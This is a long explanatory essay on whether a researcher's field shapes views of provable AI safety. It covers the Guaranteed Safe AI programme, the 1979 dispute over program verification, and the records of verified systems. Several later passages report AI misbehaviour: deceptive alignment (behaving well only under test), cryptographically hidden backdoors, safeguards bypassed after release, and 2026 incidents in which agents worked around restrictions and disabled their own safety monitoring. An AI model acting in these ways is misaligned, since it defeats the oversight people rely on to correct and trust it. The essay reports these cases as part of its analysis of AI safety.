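# How disciplinary background shapes judgements of provable AI safety

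## What is in dispute, and how three fields judge safety evidence

Provable AI safety is the position that developers should deploy advanced AI systems only with a mathematical guarantee that they will stay within stated limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper behind the best-known programme of this kind, compares advanced AI with aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, which must already pass rigorous safety certification. Critics answer that no one can describe the relevant parts of the world precisely enough for such a guarantee to mean much, or that the money and talent would do more good elsewhere.

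A common explanation for the split is disciplinary background. People from formal methods (the field that specifies systems mathematically and proves that they meet the specification), programming languages or control theory supposedly want proofs, while people from machine learning want experiments. Testing this explanation requires knowing what a proof about a program is, because much of the disagreement is about what proofs leave out.

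### A proof about a small program

The first example in the beginners' guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, is a function that computes the absolute value of a whole number. It takes a number x and returns a number y, which is −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. The programmer attaches a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Here the specification is 0 ≤ y, which means the result must never be negative.

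A tester runs the function on 3, −7 and 0 and checks the results. Property-based testing automates this by generating thousands of inputs and checking that 0 ≤ y for each. Both methods provide evidence only about the inputs tried. A proof instead splits the inputs into two cases. If x is below zero, y equals −x, which is above zero. If x is zero or more, y equals x, so y is also zero or more. These are the only cases, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the program. Formal verification means proving, usually with a machine-checked proof, that a system satisfies a specification in every case the model covers.

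The specification can still be wrong. If the programmer wants the absolute value of x but specifies only that 0 ≤ y, Dafny will also certify a function that ignores its input and always returns 0. To rule that function out, the programmer has to add that y equals either x or −x. A prover cannot detect the omission because it checks the code against the written specification, not against what the programmer intended.

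The model can be wrong too. Dafny's integers are unbounded, while an ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. In OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal to extend Java's standard library, the developers noted that Java's absolute-value function returns that number unchanged, as a negative. This is one input in about 4.3 billion. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it, and a proof over unlimited integers could not detect the failure. An experienced tester would try the extreme values first, and a verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic would reject the function until someone added a precondition, an explicit assumption about the input, to exclude the bad case. Testing every input is feasible here, but for a function of two such numbers it would take almost six centuries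 at a billion runs a second.

Real software has failed this way. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a search routine from a well-known textbook, where the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved it correct and then tested it. The routine found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum, and on lists of about a billion items the sum could overflow into a negative number. Nobody noticed for two decades. Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program even after proving it correct. A verification researcher can conclude instead that the proof needed a better model of the machine.

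The terms "sound" and "complete" recur in these arguments. A prover is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it certifies every true one. Dafny is not complete, so when it rejects a program, the code may conflict with the specification or Dafny may have failed to find a proof that exists. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) applies the same terms to models of the world. A model is sound if every statement in it is true, and complete if every truth about the world can be deduced from it. Safety needs only soundness, so a model can be accurate without being exact, for example by giving a temperature as below 50 degrees.

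Such a model is a sound over-approximation. It covers everything the real system can do, so anything proved about all the model's behaviours also holds for the real system. But it also covers things the real system cannot do, and these can make it impossible to prove that a safe system is safe. If a model of traffic lets every other driver do anything at all, it contains a crash in almost every situation, and no self-driving car can be proved safe in it.

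### The Guaranteed Safe AI architecture

Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI) to a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI's outputs against a specification and a world model. A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier needs one to check that a robot will not injure anyone, because that rule relates the robot's inputs to outcomes in its surroundings. It does not need one for the absolute-value function, whose specification relates input to output.

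The proposals differ in how much rigour they require of each part, and Dalrymple and colleagues graded the options. World models range from none, with the assumptions left implicit in training data, through learned simulators and causal models audited by human experts, to verified abstractions of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers have eleven grades, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and property-based testing at level 3. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where developers know after a finite run how much of the case space remains uncovered. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and its limiting case is a proof that this probability is zero relative to the world model.

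In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, described how the parts work in sequence. People pose a problem together with a formal specification that includes the safety criteria. The AI can use any computation to find a solution, which it returns with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A gatekeeper, the component between the AI and the world, checks the proof and lets the solution take effect only if the proof holds. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI. After deployment, a monitor compares what happens with the world model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge.

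Dalrymple and colleagues calculated how much risk can remain after a policy is proved safe. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved a policy safe for n steps relative to that model. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and about 37 per cent over 1,000. The proof is valid in both cases but gives no information about ε. They argue that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that operators can keep n small by repeatedly verifying for short periods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a prominent critic, doubts that anyone can build an over-approximation that is both sound and tight enough to be useful.

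### Weights, software and the world

Arguments about "proving AI safe" often go wrong because the speakers mean proofs about different things. One is the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have proved bounds on the behaviour of small networks, but Omohundro agreed that the approach is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the design behind today's language models. Hatfield-Dodds had called the weights intractable to reason about, and Ammann largely agreed, adding that GSAI guarantees concern the formal world model and were never meant to concern large models. The objection is therefore correct but does little to weaken the GSAI proposal.

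The software that an AI writes is the same kind of object as the absolute-value function. Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of translating C code into Rust. The specification requires that the two programs behave alike and that the new one be free of named classes of security flaw. The world model amounts to limits on the inputs and on what an attacker can do. Few people on either side doubt that this can work. Ammann pointed to seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full correctness proof. People disagree about how much it matters. One commenter on her post welcomed better software security but denied that it was really an AI safety agenda, then later conceded that it could be part of one.

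An AI's effects on the world are the hardest to prove anything about. The position paper's examples include a household robot that must never harm the people around it and a "climate agent" whose geoengineering plans would verifiably stabilise the climate. Such proofs are only as good as their models of bodies, homes or ecosystems. Ammann herself ruled out chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and named electrical grids and supply chains as better candidates. A researcher can consistently accept proofs about software, reject proofs about weights and be undecided about the grid, so a general question about "provable safety" is a poor way to measure that person's opinion.

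### What each field counts as evidence

Researchers in formal methods and programming languages accept a result if it covers all cases under explicitly stated assumptions. A single counterexample defeats a claim, however rare the case. By that standard Java's absolute-value function is wrong, although it fails on only one input in 4.3 billion. That rarity doesn't make it safe, since an attacker can choose the input. Omohundro applied this standard to AI. He argued that a complex system without a formal proof of its safety properties is very likely unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit any remaining flaw. The weakness of this standard is that an assumption nobody thought to write down escapes scrutiny, as happened with Bentley's search routine.

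Control theory, the study of steering physical systems by feedback, also values guarantees, but it derives them from a model of the machine. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a valuable contribution in the control community typically requires a formal certificate of safety or stability, and optimal performance comes second. The field has reason for this ordering, since John Doyle showed in 1978 that a standard type of optimal controller has no guaranteed safety margins.

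Such certificates usually use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall as the system runs. Suppose a device's deviation from its target, x, becomes ax after each second, where a is between −0.9 and 0.9. Take V = x². After each second V is at most 0.81 times what it was, so the deviation shrinks toward zero from any starting point and for every a in the range. If wear in the device pushes a to 1.1, the proof remains valid for the range it assumed, but the deviation grows every second. Control researchers know this well and spend much of their effort on uncertainty in the model.

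According to *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), control theory takes the dynamics as known, while reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, treats them as unknown and learns them. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) traces a series of joint sessions between the two communities at the main control conference back to 2016, so "trained in control theory" is already a blurred category.

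Empirical machine learning judges by measured performance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes benchmarks as the field's "iron rule", under which researchers justify a new method by beating the best earlier score on a shared test. The score is an average over the test set. For n examples, the empirical error is the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) divided by n, where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. This estimates the error on new cases if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases, and are numerous enough. Java's absolute-value function for integers is wrong for only one input, so it would score very well on such a test. If an adversary chooses the inputs, or the surroundings change, the new cases no longer come from the same distribution as the test data,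 and the score is much weaker evidence.

This habit comes partly from necessity, because nobody can write down a specification for telling a dog from a cat in a photograph, so people train networks to do it. The rest comes from experience. Classical learning theory gave clean guarantees for simple models, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how neural networks then learned and generalised better than the theory could guarantee or explain. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites the best-known problem for the theory: deep networks can fit random noise, so a limited capacity to memorise cannot explain their good performance. Meanwhile, laboratories used scaling laws, measured curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, to decide how to spend their budgets.

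Machine-learning researchers came to distrust theory that does not predict, but not mathematics in general. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of deep learning, and they observe that the promising work emphasizes accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes a similar view of safety, which the company treats as a science in which it learns from gradual deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". It also allows that future AI might make formal verification practical at scale.

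These habits influence what scientists call research taste, a researcher's judgement of which problems and methods are worth pursuing before results are in. Much of the GSAI dispute is about taste in this sense. Ammann claimed only that the programme deserved serious investment before there was evidence, not that it would succeed.

### Four possible links between training and opinion

Suppose a survey found that verification researchers favour provable safety and machine-learning researchers do not. At least four mechanisms would produce that result, and the correlation alone would not show which of them were responsible.

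Training may shape judgements by supplying knowledge. People who have verified software know how much work a proof takes and which specifications are hard to write, while experience training large models teaches how those models fail. If such knowledge explains the disagreement, people's opinions on each claim should depend on their expertise in its subject, and the gap should narrow once the two sides share what they know. Verification experts might even be more pessimistic than outsiders about the hard cases.

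Two people with different habits of judging evidence could agree on every fact about a demonstration, including its assumptions and failure rate, and still disagree on whether it shows safety. One can test for this by giving both people the same dossier and asking what further evidence would change their minds. If one asks for the missing cases and the other for a field trial, and they still disagree after agreeing on all the facts, habit is the better explanation.

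People who already crave certainty may choose formal methods, so their training may reveal this disposition rather than cause it. Only tracking opinions over time can show this self-selection, either by recording students' opinions before they specialise or by following people who switch fields. If someone's view stays the same after years in a new discipline, it probably did not come from the old one.

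If career interest shapes researchers' opinions, those opinions should shift with money and standing, for example after a new job or grant that brings no new information. Researchers should also favour their own field more in signed statements than in anonymous answers or bets. Statements against interest, such as a specialist in proofs advising against funding them, are evidence against this explanation.

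Individual cases can contradict the simple story. Another commenter on Ammann's post was a self-described fan of formal verification who had done part of a doctorate in program synthesis (the automatic construction of programs from specifications). This commenter broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds and asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. "Sound over-approximation" is a term from formal methods, and the commenter's training seems to have sharpened the doubt.

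## The earlier dispute over proving programs correct, 1979 to 2017

In his reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Omohundro traced today's scepticism about proofs to an older dispute. He said three computer scientists set their field back by decades when they attacked program verification in 1979. Enough time has passed to check which side's predictions came true, and whether the two sides came from different fields.

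### Why people believe proofs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed in 1962 that programmers debug machine-checked proofs instead of programs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that supporters of this idea misunderstood why anyone believes a proof. McCarthy (1985) was still defending the idea six years later.

In their account, a mathematical proof starts as a message. Its author explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in further work. Mathematicians gain confidence in a proof through this social process, because individuals who check the logic often miss errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Later, an American and a Japanese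 group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group obtained the American result.

De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs could never go through this process. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof. Nobody would read the proof, so nobody would find its errors or build on it, and the programmer would have to take it on faith.

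Some of their objections do not depend on whether anyone reads the proofs. Customers' wishes are informal, so someone has to translate them into a formal specification, and no proof covers the translation. The French national railway's payroll alone involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Real programs also change constantly, and the three authors saw no reason to expect a proof to survive a one-line change, or proofs of small parts to add up to a proof of a large system. They also feared what they called the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors because verified programs were expected to have none.

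De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as bridge engineers do, rather than perfection. They called verification "bound to fail", but added that they were only arguing against it and did not want research confined to any single approach.

### The first replies

The journal printed ten pages of letters under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Every writer who gave a company address largely agreed with the article. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, could not recall one case in which a proof would have helped. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 per cent of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing programs. Only 17 per cent of that time, or about 8 per cent of all hours, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Hill found that the expensive mistakes were in the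 specifications, where a proof would not catch them.

Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI International, objected that an unproved program is like a conjecture in mathematics, and that a few successful tests do not turn it into a theorem. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University wrote the longest reply. He conceded that nobody can prove that a program does what its users want, but he disputed the claim that proofs fail to scale. He argued that a program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, provided each subroutine has stated conditions on its inputs and outputs. Changing one subroutine leaves the other proofs valid as long as its conditions still hold. To the objection that the proofs are unreadable, he replied that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and that people trust the compiler instead.

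Maurer also described a program proof that did spread as a message. A colleague could not show that a short sorting program always stops. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers and compares the number at position I with the next one. If they are in order, it moves forward one place. If not, it swaps them and moves back one place, so it might move back and forth for ever. Maurer had left and was a mile down the motorway when he saw the answer, and he drove back to explain it. His proof uses the quantity 2U − I + 99, where U is the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. Moving forward without a swap raises I by one, so the quantity falls by one. A swap lowers both U and I by one, so the quantity again falls by one, except at the very start of the list, where the program cannot move back and the quantity falls by three. The quantity is a whole number that never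 goes below zero, so it cannot keep falling, and the program must stop.

De Millo and his co-authors replied that the story supported them. Maurer had kept thinking about the program because it was short and interesting, and they doubted that he would do the same for a report-writing routine inside an accounting package. They added that nobody had objective evidence that proofs worked better than ad hoc testing, only testimonials from verifiers, "hardly a disinterested group". But De Millo and Lipton also had an interest, because a year earlier they had co-published mutation testing, a method that plants small errors in a program to see whether its tests catch them.

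Maurer's comparison with compilers has held up better than the claim that a proof needs readers. A small program can check a proof that no human would read, and the gatekeeper in Guaranteed Safe AI would do this. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accepted that mathematical proof is a social activity and argued that formal verification is compatible with that view. People still have to read the specification, so the social process remains necessary there.

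In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport wrote that the 1979 article made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He thought it contrasted sensible engineering with a version of verification that only naive people advocated, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them.

### Programs as physical causes

Nine years later the philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that deductive proof can establish the properties of an algorithm, because an algorithm is an abstract structure. But a running program is part of a physical machine, and people learn how physical things behave only from experience. In his view, no proof could therefore guarantee what a running program will do, even with better tools.

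In the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that he was attacking the position of Tony Hoare, who had created the standard logic for reasoning about programs in 1969. Hoare wrote that year that programming is an exact science, in which pure deduction can in principle reveal all the consequences of running a program.

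The logician Jon Barwise (1989) tried to settle the matter in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He pointed out that all applied mathematics proves things about a model and relies on other evidence that the model fits the world. Fetzer was therefore right that a proof alone cannot establish a physical fact, but the same is true of an engineer's calculations for a bridge. Barwise thought computers were easier to model than most things, since people design them and know how they work. Other correspondents, Bevier, Smith and Young, had similarly argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and the mathematical function it computes is small.

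Barwise saw a harder problem in showing that an algorithm is the right one for the place where people will use it. A proof that a program carries out the algorithm does not show this. Showing it would require a model of the surroundings and of the users, including their beliefs, their desires and how well they handle a mouse. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI now make much the same objection.

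Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, offered a refutation of Fetzer's claim that proving a program correct is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. Such a proof is worthless in practice, and it can be written by accident. According to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), Lipton described showing that a program met its specification and then noticing that any program would have met it.

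### Hoare's question

By the mid-1990s software controlled aircraft and telephone exchanges, and almost none of it had been proved correct. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, asked why the disasters his field had predicted had not happened. He credited ordinary engineering: strict design reviews, severe testing, years of correcting errors in products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Telephone companies, for example, ran programs that continually looked for implausible records and reset them, which raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

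Hoare thought that debugging works because some errors show up almost at once and others hardly ever. Testers quickly find the first kind, and users can live with the second. He made a rough calculation for a mature system in which a typical remaining error would recur only once in 5,000 years, but users still discover 100 new errors a year. The code must then contain about 100 × 5,000, or half a million, errors. Correcting 100 a year would take 1,000 years to reduce the error rate by a fifth, so leaving them alone is often cheaper.

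He still gave theory considerable credit. Research on proofs had shown why some ways of structuring programs are easier to reason about, and programmers had adopted those structures without doing the proofs. He advised his colleagues to concentrate on critical parts such as the protocols that synchronise processes, where tests can miss errors for years. Computational Complexity quotes a later comment on his 1969 paper, in which he called himself "the most mistaken" of the researchers who had expected programmers to welcome formal methods.

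Hoare cited a count by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. By Hoare's account, software errors explained only about ten of several thousand deaths linked to computers. MacKenzie's 1994 paper roughly estimated 1,100 such deaths up to the end of 1992, and attributed about 3 per cent to software errors and more than 90 per cent to the way people and computers interacted. Software errors are a small share in both versions. The large share attributed to interaction is consistent with a criticism in Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) that Hoare mentioned operators only as a source of error and ignored their part in keeping systems running.

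Hoare's argument has a more serious gap, because attackers deliberately look for rare errors. In a blog post with Hoare's title, the compiler researcher John Regehr agreed that proofs of real software remained extremely difficult and that industry had not adopted them. But he made an exception for security, where he knew of no better solution than fully verifying security properties. Omohundro argues for proofs on the same grounds, with powerful AI as the attacker.

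### MacKenzie on rival ideas of proof

De Millo and Lipton (2010), in *Too Much Debate?*, called MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) the definitive history of their article and its consequences. MacKenzie found that the people in these disputes often meant different things by "proof". To many logicians and computer scientists, a proof is a sequence of steps that a machine could check, while to most mathematicians it is an argument that convinces other mathematicians. He called such differences "cultures of proving".

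One of his main cases was VIPER, a microprocessor that British defence researchers designed for safety-critical uses. The government advertised it as having a proof of correctness. Outside reviewers who used a stricter, machine-checked standard disagreed, and in 1991 a company that had licensed the technology sued the Ministry of Defence for misrepresentation. The company went into liquidation before a court could decide what counts as a proof. The technical disagreement over evidence was almost entirely among people who favoured formal verification.

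### The record of verified systems

In 1979 De Millo and colleagues could say that nobody had verified a working system. This was no longer true by 1998, when line 14 of the Paris Métro opened with safety-critical control software that its developers had proved correct using the B method, a technique for deriving programs from specifications. Most of the argument is now about three later cases.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the core of an operating system, its kernel, meets its specification (*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, 2009). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 11 person-years, and the whole project, including new tools, took about 20. Testing and earlier use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found another 144. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written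 assembly code were correct. Later work extended it to the compiled code, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

These figures support both sides. The verifier eventually reported success, which De Millo and colleagues had said would never happen for a real program. But at the same rate, proofs for ten million lines of code would take more than 12,000 person-years. Changes also took a lot of work. In one case the team altered less than 5 per cent of the code, and updating the proof took about 17 per cent of the original proof effort, which was out of proportion to the edit. Still, the proof survived the change, so the 1979 claim was too strong.

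CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr (2011) tested it alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tried failed on some valid program. CompCert's few failures came from parts that the proof did not cover, such as the front end that reads the source code. After about six years of processor time, they had found no errors in its verified middle section, although every other compiler had errors there. De Millo and colleagues had demanded this objective comparison in 1979, and on this kind of program proof did better.

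Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several machines. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca's team found none in the proved protocols, the kind of component where Hoare had advised his colleagues to use proofs.

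The sceptics were therefore right about specifications, cost and the danger of trusting a "verified" label too much. They were wrong that large proofs would never succeed, that small proofs could not combine into large ones, and that a proof needs human readers to be worth anything. De Millo and Lipton stood by their predictions in 2010, writing that there were no human proofs of real systems and asking where the formal specification of Windows 7 was. No such specification existed, but the seL4 proof had appeared the year before.

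### Did the article set computer science back by decades?

Three sources give Omohundro's claim some support, but none includes figures. Vardi (2010), in *More Debate, Please!*, wrote that the 1979 article convinced many computer scientists that verification was a futile area of research. The blog Computational Complexity reported that funding fell and students stayed away, and a verification researcher commented there that many people had lost their jobs.

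Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. In 1989, Barwise described verification as a big business that cost millions of dollars a year. Research on model checking, which automatically searches all the states a system's model can reach, grew during the supposed lost decades, and Vardi noted that it won a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. De Millo and Lipton complained that verification researchers had not responded to their article and hardly ever cited it.

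Slow progress also has explanations unrelated to the article. The logic-programming researcher Maarten van Emden observed that verification projects dating from the late 1960s had not changed how people build software after more than twenty years, and about half of that time came before 1979. Hoare's explanation was that industry had found cheaper ways to make software reliable enough. Even in 2009, with far better tools and computers, the seL4 proof took 11 person-years, and the labour required for such proofs began to fall steeply only when machines started writing them in 2025. The article probably reduced the field's funding and recruitment somewhat, but the evidence falls far short of showing that it delayed progress by decades.

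### Which fields the two camps came from

The critics of program proofs came largely from the fields that supposedly favour them. Perlis had won the first Turing Award for his work on programming techniques and compilers, and he and his two co-authors first presented their argument at a leading conference on programming languages. Van Emden, who also doubted that verification was useful in practice, worked on logic. On the other side, Victor Basili, known for empirical studies of software projects, and Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, signed the letter against Fetzer.

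Some later evidence also went against what the researchers' backgrounds would suggest. Yang and colleagues, who researched software testing, produced some of the best evidence for proofs. Two of the researchers who found the 16 bugs in verified systems, Kaiyuan Zhang and Xi Wang, helped publish a verified kernel in the same year. Hoare's admission went against his own interest, so career loyalty cannot explain it.

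The kind of software people worked on seems to explain their opinions better than their field does, though not in every case. Hill worked on statistical software, where the serious errors were in the specifications, so proofs offered him little. H. Lienhard is an exception. His company's laboratory had developed a language for real-time programs, and he worried about the reliability of control systems, but he too thought verification had failed. Verification researchers worked on algorithms, and later on kernels and compilers, whose specifications are more stable and whose errors affect every program that relies on them. The letters are weak evidence by themselves, since readers with strong feelings are more likely to write, but the later track record shows the same pattern.

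Formal-methods experts still disagree about how necessary their methods are. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 of them whether people can design trustworthy systems without formal methods. About 38 per cent answered "definitely" or "probably", and 62 per cent answered "probably not" or "definitely not". Some experts who chose opposite answers held the same view but were thinking of different systems, some simple and others complex.

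## The Guaranteed Safe AI paper: its authors and its view of testing

Seventeen people signed the Guaranteed Safe AI position paper, which appeared in May 2024, and most of them were not trained in formal methods. Twelve had finished a doctorate by then, and four of them had written their theses in formal methods. This suggests that training in formal methods does not decide who finds proof plausible.

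### Who the authors are

The count gives each author one field for their doctorate, based on the thesis topic rather than the department's name, and one for the work they are best known for. Formal methods includes the logic of programs. The count excludes unfinished doctorates, so it leaves out Skalse, one of the two lead authors, who was still working on his.

| Field | Doctorate | Best-known work |
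|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | 4: Barrett, Halpern, Seshia, Wing | 4: Abate, Barrett, Seshia, Wing |
| Control theory | 1: Abate | 0 |
| AI and machine learning | 2: Bengio, Russell | 6: Bengio, Omohundro, Russell, Skalse, Szegedy, Zhao |
| Physics | 2: Omohundro, Tegmark | 1: Tegmark |
| Cognitive science | 1: Tenenbaum | 2: Tan, Tenenbaum |
| Other | 2: Szegedy (mathematics), Zhao (mechanical engineering) | 1: Halpern (logic of knowledge and causation) |
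| None, or a short academic record | 5: Ammann, Dalrymple, Goldhaber, Skalse, Tan | 3: Ammann, Dalrymple, Goldhaber |

Some of these decisions could have been made differently. Alessandro Abate's thesis was about the probability that a partly random system stays within a safe region, which many people would call verification. Counting it as formal methods would raise the first figure to five of twelve.

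The formal-methods authors also did not initiate or lead the paper. Dalrymple and colleagues list two lead authors and six core authors, only one of whom, Sanjit Seshia, has a doctorate in formal methods. Clark Barrett, Joseph Halpern and Jeannette Wing were contributing authors. According to the acknowledgements, the paper grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and David Dalrymple realised how similar their plans were. None of the four trained in formal methods.

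Still, machine learning is a far larger field than formal methods, so four formal methods doctorates out of twelve is many more than a random sample of computer scientists would include. Training in formal methods probably makes a researcher more likely to support the programme, but many supporters don't have that training. The author list can't support a much stronger conclusion, because the organisers chose whom to ask and refusals usually go unrecorded, although Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom the authors thank for his feedback, is known to have declined to be a co-author.

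The authors' training shows more clearly in which part of the system each of them thinks people can build. Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, wants to train neural networks to estimate how probable each theory of the world is, given the data. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, his central worry is an AI that is confidently wrong about harm. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts that a drug is harmless and the other that it kills. A system that keeps only one theory may report no danger, while a system that keeps both reports a 50 per cent chance of death.

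Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both physicists by training, want world models derived from the laws of physics. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, is known for modelling human thought with probabilistic programs, and the paper recommends such programs for world models. Christian Szegedy is known for his work in deep learning and wants to train networks to translate the whole mathematical literature into machine-checkable form. Ding Zhao fits the disciplinary explanation less well, because his doctoral work developed faster ways to test automated vehicles, yet he co-wrote a paper whose main negative claim is that testing is not enough.

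### The case against relying on tests

The first reason for that claim is that testing can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, and make it cryptographically hard to detect. When attackers choose the inputs, a clean test record may only mean that the testers were less skilled than the attackers.

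Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can produce numbers. For example, they infer that a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once in a million miles. The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of p per mile, the chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p of about 3/n, so a million miles without a failure support a rate below three per million with 95 per cent confidence, and a rate below one per million with only about 63 per cent confidence.

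Ruling out rare catastrophes takes much more testing. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Software can be tested faster than cars, since a million copies running in parallel would finish in about four months.

Testing more copies does not help if the test conditions differ from the conditions of use, and most of the paper's argument rests on this. Once human drivers are used to automated cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, which would invalidate the results from the million miles. Powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then, a possibility known as deceptive alignment.

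Knowing how a system works can reduce the amount of testing it needs. If two detectors each miss one attack in a thousand and their misses are independent, both will miss the same attack one time in a million. Showing that each detector misses only one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials per detector without a miss, while showing the one-in-a-million rate directly would take three million. But independence is a strong assumption. Two detectors trained on similar data may have the same blind spot, and an attacker will look for it.

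Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges to show how theory improves safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had made the opposite point, citing bridge engineers as people who achieve reliability without proofs. Both descriptions are fair, because bridge engineers calculate from models, test their materials and then add a safety margin for errors.

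The paper recommends a portfolio in which cheap evaluations continue while other researchers develop stronger methods. Its authors expect model-based guarantees to become critical from the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy. They also argue on economic grounds that developers have to repeat a thorough set of evaluations for every new model, which tempts them to cut corners, but could reuse a good specification and a scalable verifier at little extra cost.

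### The incidents of 2026

Two years later, AI companies disclosed a series of failures that their testing had not prevented. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Some of these actions occurred during evaluations. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that a few days later the company described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

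These cases show that current testing does not catch every serious failure before an agent can act on the world. They do not give a failure rate, since 19 cases could come from thousands of runs or from billions. They also include no comparison with agents whose actions had to pass a verifier, so they cannot show that proofs would have done better. Anthropic's immediate remedy was to suspend live internet access in its internal evaluations, which required no proof. The monitoring cases are a warning for both camps, because Guaranteed Safe AI also relies on a monitor after deployment, and its designers would have to keep that monitor out of the AI's reach.

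### How the paper grades rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade options for world models from 0 to 5, for specifications from 0 to 7 and for verifiers from 0 to 10. A higher grade means the option would provide more safety if it worked. The grades are easier to follow for a single system, such as a self-driving car.

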